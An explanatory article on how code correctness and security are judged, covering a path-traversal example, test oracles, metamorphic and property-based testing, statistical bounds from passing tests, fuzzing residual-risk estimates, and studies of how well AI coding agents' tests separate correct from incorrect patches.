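# Judging whether code is correct and secure, compared with writing it

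## What it means to judge a program

A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine carries out. People or AI models write these instructions as text, called source code. Anyone who wants to rely on a program first has to judge whether it does its job and whether someone can turn it against its users. Judging code is different work from writing it and takes a different amount of effort. A machine can settle some questions about a program in a second, but no complete method exists for others. The difference between judging and writing matters more now that AI models write so much code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that these models write code faster than people can review it.

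Judging a program requires a specification, which is a formal or informal statement of what the program must and must not do. It can be ten pages of logic or one sentence in an email. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* takes from Raymond Turner the idea that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over a program, meaning that where the two disagree, the program has to change. The specification can also be wrong if it misstates what the users wanted, and a program that satisfies it exactly can then be useless.

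Most programming changes code that already exists. A patch is a proposed change to that code, usually a list of lines to remove and lines to add. Developers often send a patch to a project as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal that collaborators discuss line by line while automatic checks run on it. The project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, decide whether to merge the pull request into the project. In code review, someone other than the author reads the patch before this decision. The author may now be a coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI model that reads a code base, edits it and runs commands on its own.

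Some checks don't require anyone to read the code. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and it stops with an error if the code breaks the rules of the language. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one, and a test suite is a set of such tests. A vulnerability is a defect that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner forbids. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it similarly, as a weakness that someone could exploit to violate a system's security policy.

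### A function that fetches a file

Suppose a website keeps each user's documents in a separate folder, and a developer asks a coding agent for a function that returns a file from the user's own folder, given the file's name. The agent writes three lines of Python:

```python
def read_user_file(user, name):
    path = "/srv/files/" + user + "/" + name
    return open(path).read()
```

The site sets `user` after login, so that value is trustworthy, but `name` comes from whoever sends the request. When Alice asks for `notes.txt`, the function opens `/srv/files/alice/notes.txt` and returns her notes. When she asks for `../bob/notes.txt`, it opens `/srv/files/alice/../bob/notes.txt`. In a path, `../` means "go up one folder", so this path leads to `/srv/files/bob/notes.txt`, and Alice reads Bob's notes. If she asks for `../../../etc/passwd`, she gets the system's list of accounts, which is outside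 the users' folders.

This weakness is called path traversal. Its entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, MITRE's *CWE-22*, gives nearly the same function as its first example. The entry also describes repairs that look fine but fail. Deleting the first `../` from the name leaves any second one in place. Deleting every `../` in a single pass turns the string `.../...//` into `../`. Checking that the path starts with `/srv/files/alice/` doesn't help, because the path to Bob's notes starts that way too. MITRE recommends resolving the path until no `..` or link to another location remains, and only then validating it. Here that means checking that the resolved path lies inside Alice's folder.

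Coding agents do produce code like this. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) studied 675 security-related pull requests by coding agents. They ran Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for suspicious patterns, on each project before and after the change. In 104 of the pull requests (15.4%), the change introduced at least one new warning, and path traversal accounted for 10.3% of the 853 warnings. Some warnings may concern harmless code, and the tool will have missed other flaws. The data end in August 2025, so the rates may not hold for today's agents.

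### Three separate questions

Does the function do what the developer asked for? On ordinary names, yes. Alice gets her file, and a demonstration would look perfect.

The program does something forbidden, even though the developer's request never mentioned Bob. Hardly anyone who asks for a file-fetching function thinks to add "and it must not return anybody else's files", but that requirement is still part of the specification. Someone usually writes down the finite list of things a program should do, while what it must never do mostly stays unwritten, and attackers look for the parts that nobody thought about.

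Judging a program can also mean deciding whether a project's maintainers would accept it. They might refuse even a safe patch because the project already has a function for opening files, because the patch comes without tests, or because they don't want the feature. Google separates acceptance from correctness in its code review, where every change needs three approvals. One engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the code base agrees that the change belongs there. Somebody with training in the programming language approves the style. One person can often give all three approvals, but an owner has to consider more than the logic, including whether the team has the expertise to maintain the code. Google ranks comprehensibility above correctness among the benefits of review, because people will read the code many more times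 than they write it.

The answers to these three questions can differ in any combination. A function that always returns an empty file leaks no data but is useless. A correct and safe patch can remain unmerged for months. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests by coding agents, traces many failures to merge to workflow and timing as well as to failing tests and incomplete fixes. So a figure for how often AI-written code "works" means little unless the reader knows which of the three questions was being asked.

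### Why refuting costs less than confirming

A single request for `../bob/notes.txt` disproves the claim that `read_user_file` never returns another user's file. The request returns Bob's notes, and anyone can repeat it to check. Confirming the claim would require covering every name that anyone could send, and there are about 10^36 names of exactly twenty characters from a 64-character alphabet alone.

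Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, did this arithmetic for something much simpler, a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, the same job takes about seven months. But processors now multiply 64-bit integers, and testing all 2^128 pairs at that speed would take about 10^22 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and programmers have quoted him ever since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with Karl Popper's account of science, in which an experiment can falsify a hypothesis but cannot verify it. Unlike scientists, though, engineers respond to a failed test by keeping the hypothesis (the specification) and changing the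 world (the program).

A reproducible failure is therefore quick to check. So is a claim about one known input, such as that a patch stops a crash a user reported, because a reviewer can run the program on that input and look at the result. Finding an input that breaks a program may take months, even if a colleague can then confirm the failure in a minute. The failure also has to be repeatable, and faults that appear only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment are hard to repeat. And somebody has to recognise that the output is wrong, which is easier when Bob's notes appear in Alice's browser than when a tax calculation is off by a few cents.

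The enormous numbers apply when the tester looks only at the program's inputs and outputs. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra describes confirming that a mechanism works by studying its internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too. In a repaired `read_user_file`, a reader can see that every name goes through the same resolving and checking step before anything opens a file, so one argument covers all 10^36 names. Careful human reading, automatic analysis of source code and mathematical proof all rely on arguments of this sort. The arguments get long as programs grow, and no automatic procedure can settle such questions for every possible program.

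### What an imperfect check is worth

Nearly every practical check makes mistakes in two directions. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes code that is wrong, and a false rejection when it fails code that is right. Let *a* be the share of wrong programs that the check accepts, *r* the share of correct programs that it rejects, and *w* the share of wrong programs among all those that authors submit. Of everything submitted, a fraction (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*) is correct and accepted, and a fraction *wa* is wrong and accepted. So the share of accepted code that is correct is

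(1 − *w*)(1 − *r*) / ((1 − *w*)(1 − *r*) + *wa*)

Suppose a check never rejects correct code (*r* = 0) and accepts one wrong program in ten (*a* = 0.1). On an easy task, where 30% of submissions are wrong, 1,000 submissions contain 700 correct programs and 300 wrong ones. The check accepts all 700 correct programs and 30 of the wrong ones, so about 96% of the code it accepts is correct. On a hard task, where 95% of submissions are wrong, the same check with the same error rates accepts 50 correct programs and 95 wrong ones out of 1,000, so only about 34% of the code it accepts is correct.

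The reason is easier to see in odds. The check multiplies the odds that a program is correct by (1 − *r*)/*a*, here a factor of ten, whatever the odds were before. This raises the odds from 7 to 3 to 70 to 3 on the easy task, but only from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19 on the hard task, which is still worse than even. To reach 96% on the hard task, the check could let through only about one wrong program in 440. False rejections have much less effect on the share of accepted programs that are correct. If the check rejected a fifth of all correct programs, the easy-task result would drop only from 96% to 95%, though the work spent on the rejected programs would be wasted.

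Task size alone can change *w* this much. Dijkstra noted that if each of *N* components is right with probability *p*, the whole program is right with probability roughly *p*^*N*. If each component is 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, a program of 35 components is wrong about 30% of the time, and a program of 300 is wrong about 95% of the time.

A coding agent cannot get around this limit by writing many attempts at a task and submitting one that passes the check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that with *N* independent attempts, the chance of submitting a correct program is the share of accepted programs that are correct, given by the formula above, times the chance that the check accepts at least one attempt. On the hard task, this gives 5% for one attempt and 27% for ten, and it never rises above 34%. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling.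 Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already made the same argument about test suites, and they found that code that passes is more often wrong when a weaker model wrote it. They contrast this with a proof checker, which verifies every step of a mathematical proof. It has *a* = 0, so every proof it accepts is valid, however bad the average attempt.

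A check's error rates also depend on the program's author. More capable models write fewer wrong programs, but Iyengar found that, on three sets of programming problems, their wrong programs got past the check more often.

Assuming *a* = 0.1 can be optimistic. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review patches to Django, a Python framework for building websites, and every configuration they tried accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. These patches were hard to judge because they had all already passed a test suite. They report that 16.7% of the patches that pass that suite are wrong. A reviewer with *a* = 0.45 and no false rejections would then raise the share of correct code from 83% to about 92%. On the hard task above, the same reviewer would raise it from 5% to 10%.

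The table below orders some common checks roughly from easy to hard.

| Check | What it takes | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | One run of the compiler | Nearly everything about what the program does |
| A reported crash is real | One run on the reported input | Whether other inputs also crash it |
| Old behavior still works (regression tests) | One run of the existing test suite | Behavior that no test exercises |
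| New behavior is right | A decision about what the right output is, then new tests | Inputs outside the tests, and whether the specification matches what users meant |
| No rare logic errors | A search for unusual inputs and timings, or an argument about the code's structure | Cases that the search or the argument missed |
| No vulnerabilities | An argument that covers every input an attacker could choose, and a full account of what the owner forbids | Misuse that nobody thought to forbid |

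## The test oracle problem: knowing what the right output is

A machine can run a test in a fraction of a second, but the run is useless without a way to tell whether the output is right, which testers call a test oracle. An oracle is easy to find for `read_user_file`, because Alice's notes are on the disk and anybody can compare them with what the function returned. It's harder to find one for a program that computes the drag on a new wing, because the engineers wrote the program to get an answer nobody had.

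The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described this difficulty in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if using one would be impractical. Her examples include programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". She also noticed that testers use partial oracles, which let them reject some wrong answers without knowing the right one. In an example from the testing consultancy DevelopSense, a tester who doesn't know the cosine of 72 can still reject 4.2, because cosines lie between −1 and 1.

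In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications on the subject. They found that researchers had made great progress in generating test inputs automatically but much less in checking the outputs, so checking had become the bottleneck. They sorted oracles by where the right answer comes from.

### Where the right answer comes from

A specified oracle comes from a statement of what the program must do. Its simplest form is an assertion, a condition that the program checks while it runs. In `read_user_file`, a developer could assert just before the `open` call that the resolved path lies inside Alice's folder, so a request for Bob's notes would stop the program. A contract attaches conditions to a whole function. The contract for a square-root function may require an input of at least zero and guarantee a result whose square equals the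 input, up to rounding. Someone has to think of these conditions and update them when the requirements change.

Testers can also use another program as an oracle. Regression tests compare a program's output with that of an earlier version. This works for behavior that should stay the same, but it doesn't help with new features, and it treats wrong output from old bugs as correct. Differential testing gives two separately written programs the same input and compares their outputs. A tester working on the spreadsheet program OpenOffice Calc could run thousands of random formulas in both Calc and Microsoft Excel and investigate every difference in the results.

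Comparing two programs' outputs doesn't show which program is wrong when they disagree, and it misses mistakes that both make. Excel accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, because its designers copied the error from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, to stay compatible with it. Comparing those two programs would not have revealed this error. In *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, Patel and Hierons (2018) call such comparison N-version testing and add that comparing outputs alone can't catch a program that reaches the right answer through faulty steps.

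Crashing, hanging and slowly using up all the memory are wrong in nearly any program. Barr and colleagues call a check for such behavior an implicit oracle. It requires no knowledge of what the program is for, which makes fuzzing possible. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for failures. If a fuzzer sent `read_user_file` a name containing a zero byte, Python would raise an error and the fuzzer would report it. If it sent `../bob/notes.txt`, the function would return Bob's notes without an error, and the fuzzer would report nothing. Python also raises an error when Alice asks for a file that doesn't exist, which may be what the developer wanted.

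When none of this is available, a person has to decide whether the output is right. This is slow, especially when the inputs make no sense, as with the random strings that many test generators produce. Barr and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged test cases faster and more accurately when the generator used readable strings.

### Metamorphic testing, step by step

Sometimes nobody knows the right output for any single input, but it's clear how the outputs for two inputs must relate. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, call such a rule a metamorphic relation, meaning a property that any correct program must have across two or more inputs and their outputs. Take the search page of an online shop:

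1. The tester states a relation. Adding a filter must never add results, so if R(*q*) is the set of results for a query *q*, and R(*q*, *f*) is the set with a filter *f* switched on, then R(*q*, *f*) ⊆ R(*q*).
2. The tester runs a first query. "Running shoes" returns 240 products.
3. The tester builds a second query from the first and runs it. "Running shoes" with the filter "under $50" returns 61 products.
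4. A script checks the relation. If any of the 61 products is missing from the 240, the search has a bug.

This test doesn't require anyone to know which products belong in the results. A script can repeat the last three steps for thousands of queries, though a person usually has to come up with the relation. A violation can also occur without a bug, for instance if the shop added a product between the two queries.

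If the filter does nothing, the search returns the same 240 products both times and the relation still holds. A second relation catches this bug: "under $50" and "$50 or more" must divide the 240 products between them with no overlap, and a filter that does nothing returns all 240 for both. But if a programmer has swapped the two filters, so that "under $50" returns only products that cost $50 or more, the search satisfies both relations. To catch that, someone has to compare the prices with the filter, which is a specified oracle again. Similarly, a program that computes e^*x* must satisfy f(*a*) · f(−*a*) = 1 for every *a*, but a program that computes 2^*x* by mistake also satisfies this relation.

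Even so, simple relations have found serious bugs. One such relation is that changing code that doesn't run on a given input must not change what the compiled program does on that input. Chen and colleagues report that this relation exposed more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers. Metamorphic testing also found new faults in three of the seven programs in the Siemens suite, which researchers had been studying for twenty years.

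### When an oracle comes free

For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than producing it. Sorting is the standard example, and this Python function is a nearly complete oracle for it:

```python
from collections import Counter

def sort_is_right(before, after):
    in_order = all(x <= y for x, y in zip(after, after[1:]))
    return in_order and Counter(before) == Counter(after)
```

The function checks that the output is in order and that it contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. It works for every sorting method, and its author doesn't need to know how to sort. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, adds the condition that the original list stays unchanged, and warns against expecting one particular output. If a developer asks for customers sorted by age, two 40-year-olds may appear in either order. A test that accepts only one of these orders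 adds a requirement nobody stated and rejects correct code.

Round-trip checks are nearly as good. If a program compresses a file and then decompresses it, the result must match the original byte for byte. This checks the most important property, that no data is lost, but a "compressor" that copies its input unchanged also passes, so the tester has to compare file sizes too. A reproducible crash is an easy oracle to use for a patch meant to stop it, but a patch that catches the error and returns an empty result also passes.

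A climate simulation has no known right output to compare against. Scientists can check that the simulated energy balances, or try special cases that have known solutions, but a wrong forecast can pass both checks. Search results for "running shoes" have no single correct order, so the search company has to ask people or measure what they click on. Vague requirements cause the same trouble in ordinary business software. If the request is to "remove duplicate customers", somebody has to decide whether J. Smith and John Smith at the same address are one customer or two before a test of that case can have a right answer.

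### If every oracle is a heuristic

In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner argues that no practical oracle is complete, building on a point the testing specialist Doug Hoffman made in 1998. A test that checks whether a program gives 4 for 2 + 2 would still pass if the program took ten hours, leaked memory, deleted a file or sent something to the printer. Nobody can record a machine's entire state before and after a test, and measuring more of it helps only so far, because each diagnostic command changes the state that the next one reads. Oracles can also report a failure when the program is correct. For example, a test that expects a page from a network printer within a minute will fail if a colleague has just sent a long document. Kaner therefore calls oracles heuristics, decision rules that are useful but sometimes wrong.

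If he's right, a passing test doesn't prove the program correct, even on the input it tried, and a failing test is a reason to examine the test as well as the code. It also makes sense to combine several simple oracles that miss different errors. One might check the result of a calculation, another its running time and a third its memory use. For automated testing, each has to be specific enough for a machine to apply. Kaner had trouble teaching this to his students. When asked for oracles that a program could use, they kept reciting general principles such as consistency with what users expect.

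Kaner's argument is very strong for claims about everything a program does to a machine, but weaker for narrow claims. `sort_is_right` always correctly determines whether one list of numbers is a sorted version of another, and the printer is irrelevant to that claim. The gap he describes is between the narrow claim an oracle can check and everything the users care about.

### When a language model writes the expected output

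A developer who asks a language model for tests usually gets inputs and expected outputs together. The model takes the expected outputs from either a description of the task or the code being tested. If the code is wrong and the model copies its behavior into the test, the test is certain to pass. In the notation used earlier, that test has *a* = 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds that the program is correct.

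Most tools are exposed to this problem because they put the program under test into the prompt. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a review, reports that 15 of 20 model-based methods for writing expected outputs do this. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect using wrong programs that five models had written for short Python tasks. They excluded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, since those are easy to catch, and then had the models write tests. They counted a fault as detected only if a test failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one.

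Models that saw only the task description wrote tests that detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when a model wrote the tests after the faulty code, in the same conversation. Giving models the description as well as the code raised detection by an average of only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the five models. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't eliminate the gap either. Tests written from the description alone still detected more faults when the researchers deliberately made the description vague.

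Withholding the code helps, but 25% is still low. If a program is as likely to be right as wrong, and the tests never reject correct code, passing tests written from the description alone raises the chance that the program is right from 50% to about 57%. Passing tests written after the code raises it to about 54%.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) examined the choice of test inputs separately from the choice of expected outputs. For about a third of the faults studied, model-written tests ran an input that made the faulty program misbehave, but they flagged the misbehavior for only 1–2% because the models had written the wrong expected outputs. These rates are lower than they would be for ordinary mistakes, since the study kept only the hardest fault for each task and model. When the researchers hid the code and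 had the models rewrite the expected outputs from the task description, detection rose by about 6.6 points on average. The gain appeared only in test suites chosen for their ability to detect small planted errors, not in those chosen to run as much of the code as possible.

These tasks are short and come with a description of what the code should do, but code in real projects often lacks such a description. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) used 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects. They planted faults that the projects' own tests missed and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests required the faulty behavior, while 2.4–4.8% exposed it. Most of the others passed on both the faulty and correct versions or failed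 on both. In SciPy, a library for scientific computing, one planted fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error.

A test like that causes trouble later, when somebody fixes the bug and the test fails. The experiment made such tests more likely, because the model had up to six rounds to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. But many test-generation tools work the same way, and they throw away tests that still fail, including those that fail because of a bug in the code.

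Models do better when they have information about the correct behavior. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs when the prompt included relevant context from the project, while general-purpose tests written by people caught 17.2%. The study covered regression testing at the time a developer fixes a bug, when the fix itself can show what the program should do. Descriptive names also provide some of this information. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis tested older models and replaced descriptive test and variable names with `test0` and `var0`. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at judging expected results fell by up to 15 points.

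The 2026 experiments that planted or collected faults mostly used small, cheap models, and stronger ones may be better at guessing what a developer intended. But they can't look up a decision that nobody has made, such as whether to treat J. Smith and John Smith as the same customer. The evidence supports having a model write tests from the requirement, in a new session that doesn't contain the code, and having a person check the expected outputs. The person will also miss some mistakes. In a study that Barr and colleagues cite, a tool called Daikon inferred rules from the behavior of Java programs, and the people who checked those rules judged half of the incorrect ones to be correct.

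## How much a passing test suite shows

A test suite is a partial specification. Even if every expected output is right, the suite specifies the program's behavior only on the finite set of inputs it contains. Any program that behaves correctly on those inputs passes, whatever it does on other inputs.

Here are two Python functions that are meant to decide whether a year is a leap year (`year % 4` is the remainder after dividing by 4):

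```python
def leap_a(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def leap_b(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A developer tests that 2023 is not a leap year and that 2024 and 2000 are. Both functions pass. But a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so `leap_a` is wrong about 1900 and 2100. A test for 1900 would rule out `leap_a`, but not a function that gets 1900 right and makes the same mistake everywhere else. However many tests the developer adds, some wrong function passes them all. Programmers rarely write such a function by accident, so passing tests are still evidence that the code is correct, though it's harder to say how strong that evidence is.

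### The rule of three

For random tests, there is a precise answer. Let *p* be the share of inputs on which the program fails, and suppose a tester draws *n* inputs independently. Each one passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a program passes *n* tests with no failures, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the program would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It relies on ln(1 − *p*) being close to −*p* when *p* is small.

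`leap_a` gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400-year cycle, or 0.75%. If a tester draws 400 random years from that cycle, `leap_a` passes all 400 tests about 5% of the time. The rule gives a bound of 3/400 for that many tests, also 0.75%. With 100 random years, `leap_a` passes every test 47% of the time.

Halving the bound takes twice as many tests, which is a serious problem for software that can kill people. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a target for airliners' critical systems of less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, applied to hours instead of inputs, a tester would need about 3 × 10^9 hours (more than 340,000 years) without a failure to show that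 a system meets the target.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a 10^−9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy, they would wait over a million years on average for the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years. A data center running a million simulated copies at once could complete 3 × 10^9 hours of testing in about four months, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated flights matched real ones.

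Fixing bugs during testing tends to bring diminishing returns. In data Littlewood and Strigini give from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later fixes remove rarer ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

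The rule of three also requires test inputs to follow the same distribution as inputs in real use. If a program handles only the birth years of living people, `leap_a` never fails, because the only century year between 1901 and 2099 is 2000. A bank that uses `leap_a` for loans running past 2100 gets wrong dates. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that testers had no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Usage also changes after release, and attackers choose rare inputs on purpose.

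Most test suites aren't random samples, because developers pick the inputs. That can work much better, since one test of the year 1900 is more useful than tests of 100 random years. But the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to hand-picked tests, so developers need other ways to judge a suite.

### Coverage, planted errors and properties

The most common measure is code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run. Low coverage is useful to know because a passing suite is no evidence about code it never ran. High coverage is less informative, since a function like `leap_a`, which has a single statement, gets 100% coverage from any one test.

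*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) found a moderate to high correlation between a test suite's coverage and its ability to detect faults. However, larger suites tend to have more coverage and detect more faults, and the correlation was only low to moderate after controlling for size. A review of the study on the research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2021) concludes that most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests. But developers usually have to judge a single suite rather than compare several. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) studied that situation in a large set of open-source projects and found that plain statement coverage predicted a suite's effectiveness better than more elaborate coverage measures.

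Both studies measured effectiveness by planting errors, a technique called mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the suite on the changed version, called a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

Replacing `year % 100 != 0` with `True` in `leap_b` produces a mutant that behaves exactly like `leap_a`. It survives the three original tests, which shows that no test checks an ordinary century year. Adding a test for 1900 kills it. A second mutant, which changes 400 to 200, handles 1900 correctly but 1800 incorrectly, so it survives even the larger suite. A third, which changes 100 to 25, can't be killed because any year divisible by both 4 and 25 is also divisible by 100, so the function behaves as before. Such "equivalent mutants" make mutation testing laborious, because someone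 has to work out whether each surviving mutant reveals a missing test or is just equivalent to the original.

The mutation score is useful only if planted errors stand in well for real ones. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) found that detecting mutants correlates with detecting real faults, although the available kinds of mutant don't represent every fault. Missing code is an obvious difficulty. The `read_user_file` function from the first section has no check on the path, so no mutant can remove or weaken one, and a high mutation score would not reveal that the check is missing.

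Property-based testing also uses random inputs, but it checks every output against a general rule instead of an individual expected output. The developer writes the rule, and a tool such as Hypothesis, for Python, generates the inputs (100 by default) and reduces any failure to a simple example. The choice of rule can matter more than the number of inputs. `leap_a` always satisfies the rule that leap years are divisible by 4, so testing that rule on a million random years would not reveal its bug. But any starting year would show that it breaks the rule that 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years, because it counts 100.

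### Estimating what the next input would show

A fuzzer can run millions of random inputs without a crash, and its user then has to decide when to stop. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed from how many they have seen only once. Here the inputs are the animals, and the path that an input takes through the program is its species. If *f*₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, and *n* is the number of inputs so far, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

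*f*₁/*n*

The reasoning is that each of those *f*₁ inputs would have discovered a new path if it had come last. Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimate was 447/63,600,000, or about one new path per 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, the estimate was one per 1.3 million inputs. The fuzzer found no crash in a week.

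The estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash, because such a crash would also count as a new species. For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound at 12 hours, about one in 21 million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to keep fuzzing, since it measures how much unseen behavior the fuzzer is still reaching. But it covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate, and it can miss wrong answers that don't cause a crash. For example, `leap_a` has only one path, so the fuzzer discovers nothing new after the first input, even though the bug remains.

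The estimate can also be too high or too low. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that it is too high when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input can reach many new pieces at once. In the paper's example, the first input runs 23 pieces of code and the estimated probability is 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Counting the inputs that reached new pieces, instead of the pieces themselves, cut the median error to a fifth across eight programs. On four programs with known crashes, even the corrected estimate averaged roughly 40 to 350 times the measured chance of finding a new bug, since most new code contains no crash.

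Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Many fuzzers, including the one Böhme used on libjpeg-turbo, are adaptive: they build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the run. In Böhme's 2018 tests, the estimates were still reasonably accurate with this fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially understate the risk for adaptive ones. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop the run orders of magnitude too early.

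### How well coding agents' tests sort patches

Coding agents write tests to check their own patches. The benchmark *SWT-Bench* (2024) counted such tests as successful if they failed on the buggy program and passed after the project's real fix. But a test can meet this standard and still accept a wrong patch or reject a different correct one.

In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors. They collected 619 bug reports and feature requests in ten programming languages, and 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for them. They labeled the 27,749 patches that passed the official tests for their task as correct, and the other 54,830 as incorrect. Then they had 12 combinations of model and agent write tests for each task, and ran each suite on the original program, the reference fix and every patch. The table shows four of the results.

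| Model | Fails on the buggy program and passes on the reference fix | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is a harsh standard, because a task has 133 patches on average and one mistake fails it. The differences among the top three models in that column aren't statistically significant. The two middle columns are a better measure of how useful the tests are, but they are only meaningful together, since a suite that rejects every patch catches all the wrong ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends always reporting both, along with unresolved cases and the cost of checking.

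A pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by (1 − *r*)/*a*, the factor from the first section. Based on these averages, that factor is roughly at least 4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol's tests and 4.7 for Claude Opus 5's. If half of all patches are wrong, about 81–83% of those that pass are correct. However, half of the correct patches fail GPT-5.6 Sol's tests.

One task shows how both errors arise. Caddy, a web server, failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy version and passed on the reference fix. The test did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labeled incorrect. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch labeled correct. The bug report specified neither behavior. The official tests are also a partial specification,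 and some of the disagreements in the table may come from what those tests require or omit rather than from the agents' mistakes.

The tasks are also harder than average, because Lu and colleagues removed those whose bugs a panel of models could consistently reproduce. And they didn't evaluate tests written by GPT-6 Astra, a newer model used only to produce patches.

Lu and colleagues also used wrong patches much as mutation testing uses mutants, to choose good tests for training a small model. When they selected training examples by how well the tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones, the model's tests rejected 64.4% of incorrect patches and accepted 50.3% of correct ones. With the same amount of data selected only by whether the tests accepted the reference fix, the figures were 59.0% and 44.0%. Doubling the data selected the first way raised rejection of incorrect patches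 to 72.1%, but acceptance of correct ones only to 51.6%.

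## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A program that searches for code that passes the tests might well produce a leap-year function that gets 1900 right and 1800 wrong, a mistake a programmer is unlikely to make. If `leap_a` fails a test for 1900, adding `and year != 1900` makes the test pass and is a smaller change than adding the real rule about centuries.

Automatic program repair, which predates today's coding agents, relies on this kind of search. A repair system starts with a program that fails at least one test, tries many small changes to the code, and keeps one that passes the whole suite. In *An analysis of patch plausibility and correctness* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues found that many of the patches such systems had accepted simply deleted functionality. For example, if a program crashes while reading the date of a photo, removing the code that reads dates stops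 the crash, and the suite passes unless another test needs the date. Smith, Barr and colleagues described this problem as overfitting in *Is the cure worse than the disease?* (2015). The term comes from statistics, where a model overfits if it matches the data used to build it but fails on new data. An overfitted patch is plausible, meaning that it passes the available tests, but it is still wrong.

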